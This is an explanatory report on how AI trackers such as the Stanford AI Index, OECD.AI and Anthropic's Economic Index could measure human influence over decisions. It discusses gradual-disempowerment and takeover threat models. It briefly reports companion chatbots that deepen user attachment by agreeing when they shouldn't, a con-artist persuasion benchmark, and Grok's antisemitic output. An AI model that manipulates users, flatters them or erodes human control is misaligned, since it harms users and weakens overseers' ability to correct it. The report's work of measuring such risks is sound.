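# Extending AI monitoring reports into a dashboard of human influence

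## What AI trackers are for, and what human influence means

An AI tracker is a publication or website that repeatedly reports measurements of artificial intelligence so that readers can see change over time. Governments, companies and journalists consult trackers to learn how capable AI systems have become, how much money and computing power goes into building them, and how widely people use them. Readers can compare the share of firms that use AI with the share a year earlier, but there is no comparable figure for how many of those firms' decisions a person could still reverse. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, says more broadly that AI systems are taking on more decisions in government and the economy, and that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking what happens to human decision-making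 as they do.

Many of the AI figures in circulation come from four kinds of tracker. The Institute for Human-Centered AI at Stanford University (Stanford HAI) publishes the AI Index every year. The ninth edition, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, has nine chapters on subjects ranging from research and technical performance to the economy, medicine and public opinion. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy states, gathers national AI policies and data on its website OECD.AI, which it updates throughout the year. AI developers publish usage indices based on their own records. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issues one every few months on the kinds of work people use Claude for. Research groups track computing power and capability. Epoch AI keeps databases of models, chips and data centres, and METR measures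 the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Both add figures as new models appear.

The publishers know that their coverage is incomplete. When Stanford HAI released the 2026 edition in April, *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) described a widening gap between how fast AI is advancing and people's ability to measure and manage it.

In an AI tracker, an indicator is one measured series with a fixed definition, such as the share of firms using AI. A dashboard shows several indicators side by side without combining them into one score. A car's dashboard likewise shows speed and fuel separately, because their average would be meaningless.

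### A benefits office adopts AI

Suppose a city's benefits office has forty caseworkers and handles 10,000 housing support claims a month. In the first year, it buys an AI system that reads each application, compares the stated income with tax records and drafts a letter. A caseworker reads the file and decides. In the second year, the office lets the system settle about 6,000 straightforward claims a month alone, and caseworkers decide the rest. Staff look over 600 of those 6,000 before the office pays. By the fifth year, the system settles 9,500 claims a month, and none of the eight remaining caseworkers has worked out an entitlement by hand in a long time. A survey of AI adoption would record the office as using AI in all three years, with no change.

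The difference between those years is delegation, which means handing a decision to an AI system so that the outcome follows the system's output unless somebody steps in. The office delegated 60% of its decisions in the second year and 95% in the fifth. Oversight means that a person reviews an AI decision or is in a position to stop it. In the second year, one delegated claim in ten had oversight, assuming only the reviewing staff could have stopped a payment.

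Both counts can mislead. On paper, the office delegated nothing in its first year, because a caseworker signed every letter. But if the caseworkers signed each draft after half a minute, the system was already making the decisions. Similarly, a review that never catches a mistake still counts as a review.

Human influence is the broadest of these ideas. It means the degree to which people's wants and decisions still change what happens in an economy, a state or a culture. For the office, one could test it by checking whether a family just above the old income limit receives money the month after the city council votes to raise the limit. In the first year, the manager carries out the change by telling forty people about the new rule. In the fifth, the payment depends on whether anybody can alter the system, whether the supplier cooperates, and whether anyone left in the building could tell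 if the change had worked.

People can delegate a lot to AI and still have a lot of influence. A system that applies the council's rule faithfully might give the vote more effect than forty caseworkers did when each read the rule a little differently. Similarly, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, argues that programmers would not necessarily be disempowered if they all used AI to write all their code, and that many would welcome the help. Adoption figures don't separate uses that strengthen people from those that weaken them. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given trade.

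The opposite also occurs, when people keep formal authority but lose effective influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could end or permanently diminish human control, describes this possibility. It uses a shorthand scale for effective human agency, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence, but acknowledges that a single value doesn't show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. This limitation matters for the benefits office, where the claimant, the councillor and the supplier's engineer are all human but have very different amounts of influence.

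Moon and Boudreaux offer a more exact way to describe such shifts. They use the concept of a decisive coalition from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups reach decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of participants whose agreement is enough to settle the outcome. In the office's first year, every coalition that can settle a claim includes a caseworker. In the second year, the AI system alone can settle 6,000 claims. The RAND model has three pathways by which people lose influence, and all three occur in the office. Fewer humans hold deciding roles, the AI system gains deciding power, and it controls the agenda because it also sorts which claims reach a caseworker. A count of only the decisions made by staff would miss this sorting.

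### The gradual disempowerment thesis

One office that loses control of housing claims has a local problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) argued that the same thing could happen to whole societies. In the paper's account, people lose influence step by step, without anyone seizing control, because AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for them in work, decisions and culture. Earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI had mostly described an abrupt takeover, in which AI systems seize control against their makers' wishes.

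The argument starts from the claim that economies and states currently serve human interests tolerably well. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary of the thesis by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges wars and pollution but cites longer lives and greater wealth as evidence that the balance has been positive. Kulveit and colleagues ask what keeps these systems serving people and find two sorts of control.

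People exercise explicit control on purpose, as when citizens vote, legislatures pass laws, managers give instructions, and consumers choose one product over another. They also have implicit control, because institutions cannot run without them. A company needs workers and customers. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and it has to keep them healthy, schooled and reasonably willing. This dependence works as a safeguard, though nobody designed it as one. In the benefits office, caseworkers who thought a new rule cruel could object, work slowly, talk to a newspaper or resign together, and a council planning such a rule would have to take that into account. Once the AI system settles 9,500 claims a month, the law and the council's vote are still in place, but the caseworkers' implicit control is mostly gone.

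Competition drives the process. A firm that keeps people in roles where AI does better loses business to a firm that does not, and states face similar pressure from rival states. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours, the first adopters succeed and their rivals copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems' advice, and the share price falls because the advice was better than the board's own plan. The directors still have all their legal powers, but using them has become too expensive.

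Kulveit and colleagues expect people's losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people have both the motive and the money to lobby governments and shape public opinion. A state that draws its revenue mainly from AI profits, and little from wages, has less reason to listen to its citizens. Culture affects both the economy and the state, because AI systems that produce much of what people read and watch, and keep many of them company, can change what people want, including how much they mind giving up control. People who lose influence in one area could try to defend it through another, as workers without wages could by voting for redistribution, but each remedy relies on an institution that is under the same strain. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe ends in a permanent loss of human influence, which they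 think could lead to extinction.

People can also lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use large language models (the systems behind chatbots), raises the possibility that teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone, while producing work that systematically departs from the values people would have expressed on their own. Economically important work would then drift from human values even though people were still nominally responsible for all of it.

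All of this is a contested forecast. Kulveit and colleagues argue from mechanisms and historical comparison and do not show a measured decline in human influence. The version published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is labeled *Position*, meaning that it argues for a view. 80,000 Hours thinks the problem deserves more work but says it feels very uncertain about how likely the various scenarios are.

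### Who would lose influence

The most serious objection to the thesis is that a small elite would keep power even if most people lost it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, makes this argument for a world in which AI systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue what the people in charge of them intend. Wages might vanish in that world, but people would still own capital, and AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems somehow came to earn income of their own, governments could tax it. AI might produce most of culture, but the people with money would choose what to consume. By the post's count, dozens of people control the leading countries and AI companies. They would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, few others to coordinate with, and strong reasons not to lose their own power. The author, who labels the notes very rough, guesses that scenarios in which every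 human loses power despite aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

The post also questions whether handing over decisions is bad at all. People are selfish and often incompetent. A caseworker, for example, might take eleven weeks to give a claimant the wrong answer. A well-aligned system might serve people better.

In a reply to the post, Jan Kulveit wrote that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI system does what its developer wants and approves, he thinks the thesis holds. It fails only under a far more demanding meaning, such as a system that does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. He added that property rights and taxes hold only while a state enforces them, so people who live on capital or redistribution depend more heavily on the state. In his view, culture largely forms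 the preferences that consumers act on. He also doubted that formal power will keep producing real power. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects revenue in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Kulveit argued that AI systems in a government would probably serve the institution, while the officials nominally in charge approved whatever reached them.

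Another commenter thought the royal comparison didn't help Kulveit's case, because English kings lost power through open conflict rather than by imperceptible steps. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. On that reading, the example is closer to the takeover stories that the paper set out to replace.

The dispute is over whether owners and officials will still influence what happens once AI does the work between their decisions and the results. Argument alone will not settle this, but measurement might help. The two sides are closer than they first appear, because the post accepts that competition could strip most people of influence while a few owners and officials keep theirs, without anybody plotting it. For most people, that may differ little from an outcome in which all humans lose influence. An indicator that averages "human" influence over everybody would therefore be a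 poor guide, because it could hold steady while nearly all of the influence moved to a few people.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, which is that scenarios like Kulveit's include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows them down, and so depict a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have fought over new technologies. They also act on what they expect. When depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, fear of losing control to AI could set off resistance well before AI systems are able to take that control. The possibility of resistance is a good reason not to extend any trend line on a dashboard very far. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the mechanisms in these scenarios, because resistance needs leverage, and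 the last eight caseworkers would have little leverage over the council if they went on strike.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests waiting, because a gradual process leaves time to understand it and respond. This is sensible if somebody is monitoring the process and the means to respond still exist when they are needed. Kulveit and colleagues called for measurement and proposed metrics including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. *Tracking AI Influence*, a small website, already gathers some indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and social life.

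A fuller dashboard of human influence would have to show who decides in a benefits office, a bank or a ministry, who checks those decisions and whether they catch anything, and who can change course. Who decides is a question of delegation, which includes who sets the rules and who picks the cases that people see. On changing course, Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the expertise and institutional knowledge to do it. The benefits office could test this by switching its system off for a day and counting how many claims eight caseworkers can settle.

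## The Stanford AI Index and OECD.AI

The AI Index and OECD.AI are the broadest AI trackers. They cover money, research, laws and public attitudes as well as the technology itself, so they are natural places to look for regular figures on who decides in benefits offices and ministries. Both publishers have come close to providing such figures. In 2026 Stanford HAI added human agency and human oversight to its list of what responsible AI requires, though it had no regular data on either. The OECD lets readers filter its AI incident records by how autonomous the system was, but the monthly totals that Stanford HAI reprints don't include a breakdown by autonomy.

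### How Stanford HAI compiles the AI Index

A small staff compiles the AI Index under an eighteen-member steering committee, chaired by Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International. Most members are academics, but Stanford HAI also lists people from Anthropic, Google, Salesforce and JPMorgan Chase. Much of the data comes from outside organisations. Epoch AI contributes data on AI models, GitHub on software projects, and LinkedIn and the labour-market analyst Lightcast on jobs and skills. The consultancy McKinsey contributes data from its surveys of companies.

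This arrangement lets a small team cover a large field, but limits what the team can report. None of these partners routinely records how often a caseworker overrules an AI system. The yearly cycle also adds a delay. The 2026 edition mostly describes 2025, so by October 2026 some of its survey answers were probably a year old.

The research and development chapter covers AI models, data centres, scientific papers and patents, and the technical performance chapter reports scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. The economy chapter covers investment, adoption and jobs. Science and medicine each have their own chapter for the first time, and there are also chapters on education, policy and public opinion. Of the nine chapters, the one on responsible AI is the most relevant to human influence.

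According to Stanford HAI, 88% of organisations had adopted AI, and generative AI had reached 53% of the population within three years. It also reported adoption of 64% in the United Arab Emirates, 61% in Singapore and 28.3% in the United States, which ranked 24th. The 53% figure is hard to reconcile with the country figures if both use the same definition. Only 23 countries in the ranking exceed 28.3%, so a worldwide average of 53% would require those countries to contain most of the world's people and to have very high adoption. More likely, the figures come from different surveys or cover different populations, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

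None of these numbers would show a difference between the benefits office's first year and its fifth. Stanford HAI's finding about agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code or sending messages, comes closer. It reports that the deployment of agents remained in single digits in nearly all business functions. Next to the 88%, this suggests that most organisations were using AI mainly to assist their staff. But agent deployment only loosely indicates how much organisations delegate to AI, because it would include an agent that drafts emails and waits for approval but might leave out a system that settles 6,000 claims a month by a fixed procedure.

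The main policy findings concern the laws and strategies governments adopt. In 2025, the first prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act took effect, the United States moved towards deregulation, and Japan, South Korea and Italy passed national AI laws. Stanford HAI also tracks "AI sovereignty", which broadly means a country's control over the AI systems and infrastructure it depends on. Sovereignty affects who makes decisions, but it concerns the balance between countries, so a ministry could run its own model in a domestic data centre and still let the model decide every claim.

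The public opinion findings cover trust and expectations. In the United States, 31% of respondents trusted their own government to regulate AI, the lowest share among the countries surveyed. Among experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. These answers are useful because people who distrust their government may be quicker to resist. They don't show whether anyone has succeeded in getting a human to reconsider an AI system's decision, which pollsters could ask about just as easily.

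### Two new dimensions without data

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the third chapter of the AI Index, begins with a framework of the qualities that responsible AI requires. Each has a definition, an example and a list of the official guidelines behind it. The 2026 edition added environmental sustainability, "autonomy and human agency", and "human oversight and contestability" to the framework.

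Stanford HAI defines autonomy and human agency as people's ability to choose for themselves and know what they are choosing, without AI systems "unduly manipulating, coercing, or replacing their decisions". Its example is a well-being chatbot that makes clear it is not human, avoids prescribing life-changing steps, and directs users to expert help when the risk is high.

The definition of human oversight and contestability requires people to play a real part "where appropriate". People must be able to contest or overturn a decision made with AI's help, and to obtain redress. Its example is an employer that uses AI to screen job applicants. A person reviews every adverse decision. The employer tells candidates about the AI and explains the key factors, and candidates have a clear way to ask a human to reconsider.

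These definitions cover much of what went wrong in the benefits office. "Replacing their decisions" describes the move from forty caseworkers to eight, and a claimant with nobody to appeal to has lost contestability. However, the definitions leave open when replacement is undue and where human involvement is appropriate, and researchers would have to agree on both before they could count the same thing. The definitions also focus on individuals who deal with an AI system. They are less useful for collective influence, such as whether the council's vote to raise the income limit still changes what the office pays.

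No regular data series supports either definition. The chapter has sections with data on privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety, but none on agency or oversight. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the available data is scarce and not detailed enough to map AI systems onto the dimensions.

The framework's only named measure of autonomy and human agency is MakeMePay, an OpenAI benchmark in which one language model plays a con artist and tries to persuade another to hand over money. Stanford HAI includes it in a table of nine responsible AI benchmarks and seven leading models. A tick in the table means that the developer reported a result, so a tick for MakeMePay would not show how persuasive the model was. Most of the cells are empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has results for more than two benchmarks. If developers published their MakeMePay scores every year, the scores would measure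 a threat to human agency, but only by testing models on other models, without human participants.

The chapter's pages on AI companions, the chatbots people use for conversation and emotional support, contain evidence more closely connected to people's choices. Kaffee and colleagues (2025) wrote 368 prompts like those lonely or attached users might send, and classified the replies of four models. Replies that deepened the attachment, such as by agreeing with users when the model shouldn't or isolating them from other relationships, were more common than replies that kept a boundary. Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from users of Replika, a companion app, and described users who went along with harmful behaviour because they had come to trust or rely on the chatbot. Both are single studies, but the 368 prompts could become an indicator if somebody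 ran them on the leading models every year, because the prompts would stay fixed while the models changed.

The chapter also draws on a survey of business leaders that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey in 2024 and 2025, without respondents from China. The 2025 survey listed "autonomous/unintended system actions" as a risk for the first time. Of the organisations surveyed, 44% considered this risk relevant and 29% were actively mitigating it. Assuming that those mitigating the risk also considered it relevant, about a third of the organisations that considered it relevant were apparently not actively mitigating it.

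The survey also covers responsibility inside companies. The share of organisations without any responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11% in a year. The share that gave main responsibility for AI governance to dedicated AI governance roles rose from 14% to 17%. (The chapter's summary of highlights misreports this 17% share as 17% growth.) Only 5% had no function in charge, down from 9%. This is progress, but these questions measure formal responsibility. The benefits office's answers would improve if it appointed a head of AI governance, even if its last experienced caseworker left the same month.

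### From raw data to a score: the OECD.AI Index

The OECD's Recommendation on AI, adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, contains ten principles, five of which are recommendations to national governments. In February 2026, the OECD (2026) published the method for the OECD.AI Index, which combines 28 indicators to assess how far member countries carry out those five recommendations. An expert group that included people from Stanford HAI met eight times over two years to advise on it, so the two trackers are not entirely independent.

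The OECD names five steps for turning an index's raw data into a score: harmonisation, filling gaps, normalisation, weighting and aggregation. The example below uses invented numbers and common formulas, which are not necessarily the ones the OECD chose.

Suppose one indicator is public spending on AI research. One country reports a total in dollars, while another reports euros per resident for a different year. Harmonisation puts them into the same unit and period. If a third country reports nothing, the statisticians estimate its spending, perhaps from an earlier year or from similar countries. Normalisation then puts the indicator on a scale it can share with indicators measured in laws, people or computers. A common formula is:

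score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If the lowest spender spends €2 per resident and the highest €42, a country that spends €12 scores 100 × (12 − 2) ÷ (42 − 2), or 25. Weighting sets how much each indicator counts, and aggregation combines the results, usually by averaging them. The table shows aggregation for two imaginary countries, using the five areas that the OECD recommendations cover.

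| Policy area | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Investing in AI research and development | 80 | 60 |
| Fostering an inclusive environment for AI | 70 | 60 |
| Shaping governance and policy for AI | 20 | 60 |
| Building skills and preparing for changes in work | 70 | 60 |
| International co-operation | 60 | 60 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **60** | **60** |

The two countries get the same overall score, although Country A has hardly begun on governance, because its research budget makes up the difference. Doubling the weight on governance would lower Country A's score to about 53 and leave Country B's at 60. A robustness check repeats the calculation with other weights, other ways of filling gaps in the data, or one indicator left out, to see whether the results change. According to Stanford's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), the OECD has long advised makers of composite indices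 to run such checks, start from a coherent theory and choose data carefully.

That tool is Stanford's own composite index, with weights set by a panel of experts. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) reports that the United States ranked first by a wide margin in 2023, followed by China and the United Kingdom. The choice of method affected the ranking, as smaller countries such as Singapore rose when it also took population into account. The OECD states that its own index is not intended to rank countries, although readers will probably use it that way. Nor is the index intended as an absolute measure of how far a country has carried out the recommendations. The OECD breaks the results down by component and country, and it advises care in comparing one year with the next because the indicators and data may change.

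Two of these steps would be risky in a measure of human control. It is reasonable to estimate a country's missing research spending from its neighbours' figures. But if a ministry has no figure for how many AI decisions its staff review, the gap is itself a warning sign, and filling it with an average from better-run ministries would hide it.

Normalisation could do more damage, because it can hide a decline shared by every country. Suppose officials in three countries review 10%, 30% and 50% of AI decisions. Under the formula above, the countries score 0, 50 and 100. If review rates then halve to 5%, 15% and 25%, the scores do not change. The gradual disempowerment thesis predicts this kind of decline, with competition pushing every country the same way. Fixing the ends of the scale permanently at 0% and 100%, or publishing the percentages themselves, would solve the problem.

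The OECD's principles address people's control over AI, and Stanford HAI cites them as a source for both of its new dimensions. But the index follows the OECD's five recommendations to governments, and none of these areas has human oversight as its main subject. The closest is governance and policy, where an indicator could record whether a country's law requires a person to review certain decisions, but it would not measure how often the review happens.

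The OECD's *AI Index*, an earlier outline of the project, proposed a broader version that would build on all ten principles and assess AI's trustworthiness and benefit to people as well as innovation. The narrower version is easier to defend because laws, budgets and institutions leave public records, while oversight happens inside thousands of offices that nobody inspects for this purpose.

Evidence from another index suggests that many AI laws and strategies are not put into practice. For the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, the Global Center on AI Governance worked with a network of researchers to compare 135 countries. Zawya's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, which carries the centre's announcement, gives an average score of roughly 35 out of 100. Where a country had an active framework, such as a law or a strategy,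 the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases, and in the Global South in only 45%. An oversight indicator that counted only laws would therefore overstate what many governments do.

The OECD also measures AI systems themselves. Its AI Capability Indicators, which it released in June 2025 after five years of work, describe AI's progress towards full human equivalence in nine abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity and social interaction, with one indicator for each. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the chapters of the technical report and another 25 reviewed them. The indicators bear on human influence indirectly. An AI system has to be able to do a caseworker's job before the council can manage without caseworkers, and the indicators could give early notice that AI is approaching that level. Whether the council then replaces its caseworkers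 also depends on cost, law and politics.

### Two counts of AI incidents

Newspapers often quote incident counts, which record harm that AI systems have caused or nearly caused. The AI Incident Database, an open archive of such cases launched in 2020, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Until 2022, the annual number had stayed below 100.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger. According to Stanford HAI, it recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly figure and more than the database recorded in a whole year. Its six-month average was 326 incidents a month.

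The difference comes largely from how a news report becomes an entry. Suppose the benefits office's system wrongly refuses 300 families and a local newspaper reports it. Somebody has to submit the case to the AI Incident Database, where a human editor checks whether AI was involved enough to meet the database's threshold before adding it. This produces better records, but slowly, and with a bias towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's monitor uses software that searches news in many languages, so it could pick up the article without anyone submitting it. It covers more news but has no editor to read each case in the same way.

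The OECD's definition of an incident includes injuries, damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental or labour rights. Three hundred wrongful refusals might well qualify, but they will probably appear in neither count if no journalist hears of them.

The number of recorded incidents therefore depends on several quantities:

recorded incidents = harmful events × share that the press reports × share of those that enter the database

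If 1,000 harmful events occur in a year, the press reports 10% of them, and a database captures half of those reports, the database will count 50 events. If journalists become more interested in AI and report 20% the next year, the count will double to 100 even if the number of harmful events stays the same. Harmful events can also increase because people use AI more, even if each use becomes safer. Neither the AI Index nor OECD.AI divides incidents by use, so their counts can't show whether AI has become more dangerous or just more widely used.

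Stanford HAI notes that both sources show a consistent and sharp increase. Both depend on the news media and would rise together if coverage grew, so their agreement is limited confirmation. The survey of business leaders provides a separate, partial check. The share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey excludes harm outside companies, such as fraud against individuals, so it can't show whether harm increased overall. Real harm may well have increased, but the 55% rise is a poor estimate of how much.

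Past totals also change because editors continue to add old cases. Stanford HAI warns that its figures may not match those on the database's website. A comparison between two years is more reliable when both totals come from a copy of the database made on the same day.

The bigger difficulty for a dashboard of human influence is what counts as an incident. Stanford HAI describes three examples from 2025. In one, fraudsters used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans that he was in a relationship with them. In another, scammers copied the website of a bankrupt American fabric retailer and took shoppers' money. Both caused serious harm, but the criminals controlled what the AI did. In the third, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic messages after the company relaxed its filters. This is closer to a loss of control, although xAI could still remove the content and suspend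 the replies.

An office can hand over almost every decision to AI without causing an incident. If the fifth-year system pays claimants correctly and on time, there is nothing to report, even though nobody in the office could take over from it. A dashboard that relied on incidents would show the loss of human influence only when something broke.

### What the publishers could add cheaply

Stanford HAI could ask companies about delegation in the survey it already runs with McKinsey. One more question would be useful: "Of the decisions in which your organisation uses AI, what share take effect without a person's approval?" The benefits office would have answered 0% in its first year and 54% in its second, when staff checked 600 of the 6,000 claims the system settled. In the fifth year, the answer could have been as high as 95%. Business leaders would often be guessing, and a signature after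 half a minute would still count as approval. But even rough answers would show differences in delegation among the companies counted in the 88% adoption figure.

The survey could also ask about contestability, using Stanford HAI's example of the employer. It could ask whether a person reviews every adverse decision, how many people requested reconsideration in the past year, and how many of those requests changed the result. The last number is the most useful, since an appeals process that never changes a result gives people little control. It would need context, because a system that makes few mistakes should also have few decisions overturned.

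Stanford HAI could take data on governments from an index it already uses. Its chapter on responsible AI reprints privacy and bias scores from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, based on answers collected between November 2023 and February 2024. The second edition has data up to September 2025 and includes AI in public service delivery, which covers areas such as welfare, housing and policing. Zawya reports that this was the weakest area of all and that governments often failed to disclose, monitor or oversee their own use of algorithms. Stanford HAI could add these scores with little more than another map. They would show how well governments are equipped to supervise AI, but not how many decisions they supervise.

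The incident records could also be extended with little work. A researcher who spent ten minutes on each of the 362 cases from 2025 could record, in about 60 hours, whether a person had approved the AI system's output before the harm occurred and whether anyone could have stopped it. News reports often omit these details, so the options would have to include "unknown", and a large number of unknowns would itself be informative.

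The OECD may have done part of this work already. The link that Stanford HAI provides to the OECD's incident monitor includes a search filter for autonomy levels, alongside filters for industry, type of harm and language. The OECD could publish the share of incidents at each autonomy level every month. Growth in news coverage would affect a share less than a total, because extra reporting on all kinds of incidents leaves the share unchanged. The share would still shift if journalists became especially interested in autonomous agents. The OECD would also need people to check a sample of the labels its software assigns.

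The simplest change to the OECD.AI Index would be to add one indicator of whether national law gives people a right to have a human reconsider an AI decision, and another of whether the government publishes how often people use that right. Keeping the two separate would prevent a country from offsetting missing records with a well-written law. Member governments already discuss the index through OECD working parties.

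## Developers' usage indices

AI developers have records that neither Stanford HAI nor the OECD can collect, showing what people asked an AI system to do, how often they came back to correct it, and which product they used. Anthropic has published statistics from its records since 2025 as the Anthropic Economic Index. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, publishes Signals on individual users and Enterprise Signals on companies. All three now include some measure of how much work people hand over to AI. Such measures are more closely related to human influence than user counts are, but the two companies measure the handover differently, and none of the three publications counts decisions.

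### How a conversation enters the Anthropic index

Suppose a benefits caseworker pastes a refusal letter into Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and asks for a version in plain English. Claude rewrites the letter. She asks for a warmer tone, copies the result and closes the window.

Her conversation counts only if it falls into Anthropic's sample. In *Economic primitives*, the January edition, Anthropic (2026) analysed a random sample of a million Claude.ai conversations from one week in November 2025. It also analysed a million records from its API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. The Claude.ai sample covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, so the letter could not have been selected if the office had bought a business plan.

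A Claude model processes each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it. Anthropic's researchers work with the totals and don't read the conversations. To protect privacy, they leave out any task with fewer than 15 matching conversations. According to the documentation of *aieconindex*, a software package for working with the data, the method comes from Handa and colleagues (2025) and the privacy system, Clio, from Tamkin and colleagues (2024).

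One question is which occupational task the conversation resembles. The candidates come from O*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. Empirical Economics of AI, a website that summarises research, puts their number at about 20,000 and describes a hierarchical search that narrows them from broad groups to single tasks. In November 2025, the most common match on Claude.ai was modifying software to correct errors, at 6% of conversations. The caseworker's letter and a pensioner's letter to his landlord would probably both match a task about correspondence, because the match depends on the work, not on who does it. Another question is whether the conversation is for work, coursework or personal use.

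Anthropic also distinguishes five types of interaction by how the user and Claude divided the work. The examples in the table come from the imaginary benefits office.

| Interaction type | What the user does | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, with minimal back-and-forth | Automation | "Translate this letter into Polish" |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation | "Rewrite this letter", then "make it warmer" |
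| Task iteration | Works on the task together with Claude | Augmentation | Writing a guide to the new income limit, section by section |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation | "How do lodgers affect a claim?" |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation | "Have I missed anything in this assessment?" |

The automation share is the share of conversations classified as directive or feedback loop. The caseworker's letter would count as a feedback loop, and therefore as automation, although she corrected the tone herself. If she had gone through the letter with Claude paragraph by paragraph, it could have counted as task iteration, and therefore as augmentation. About 3% of the November conversations fit none of the five types.

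Anthropic tested the newer questions, such as how much autonomy Claude had, by comparing Claude's answers with those of a human researcher. It used a small set of conversations that users had given staff permission to read by sending feedback. For API traffic, it used internal and synthetic data. Anthropic describes the measures as directionally accurate, meaning that a higher score should indicate more of the quality being measured, but the exact number may be off.

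### The automation share since 2025

The table shows the shares from four of the first five editions. The March 2025 edition also found more augmentation than automation. The 44% for February 2026 comes from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a set of third-party notes. The trade publication PPC Land also gives 53% for augmentation.

| Period of the sample | Automation on Claude.ai | Augmentation on Claude.ai | Automation in the API |
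|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | 41% | 56% | Not covered |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | Fell sharply |

The share of directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% in the roughly eight months to August 2025, which seemed to show a clear move towards delegation, but it fell back to 32% by November. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory that persists between conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It still thought that the underlying trend was towards automation, but at a slower pace than the August figure implied.

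With a million conversations, chance should move these shares by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but changing the model that classifies the conversations can move them much more. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 49% of the August conversations as automation. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) ran the same conversations through the older Sonnet 3.7 and got 45%. If the model behind the first edition's 41% classified conversations as Sonnet 3.7 did, about half of the eight-point rise came from changing the model. For November, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5, and the automation share fell by four points, the same as the difference between the two earlier models on the August conversations. Anthropic says that such effects tend to be modest, which is true compared with the gap between Claude.ai and the API but not compared with the changes between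 editions. The Claude.ai series is evidence of only a small increase in automation since the start of 2025.

The API series is even harder to interpret. Each API record is a single request and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, with no link to what came before. This matters more as people do their coding with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Learning curves*, the March edition (Anthropic, 2026), explains that Claude Code splits a coding job into smaller API calls, which the index labels as separate tasks. By February 2026, Claude Code made up a large share of the sampled traffic, and the automation share in the API had dropped. PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows are classified. That is plausible, since a fragment from the middle of a long job may not look like a user handing over a task. If so, the measured automation share fell partly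 because people were giving Claude bigger jobs.

The June 2026 edition broke the series in another way. Anthropic replaced the seven-day samples with a continuous daily sample of conversations. It also combined ordinary chats with those in Cowork, a product in which Claude can work on a task for hours. The edition's main text gives no overall automation share for Claude.ai or the API. Anthropic's website for the index lists its last update as 26 June, so February 2026 is the last point in the old series.

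### Who makes the choices

The automation share describes who does the work. A person can hand over a task and leave Claude almost nothing to decide, as when the caseworker asks it to translate a paragraph into French. In January 2026 Anthropic therefore added a separate measure of how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The translation would count as highly automated but low in autonomy.

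The two measures can give opposite rankings. In November 2025, the API had far more automation than Claude.ai, but people on Claude.ai gave the model more autonomy on average. For example, a company's software may send Claude thousands of emails to sort into categories the company has already set, while someone on Claude.ai may ask for a business plan and let Claude choose the market, prices and tone. For a dashboard of human influence, the autonomy scale better shows where Claude makes choices, although email sorting would look unimportant on that scale even when one category is "refuse".

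The June edition used the scale to compare products. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork, and higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output Anthropic compared, which include documents, websites and translations. For scripts and snippets of code, the difference was 0.53 points.

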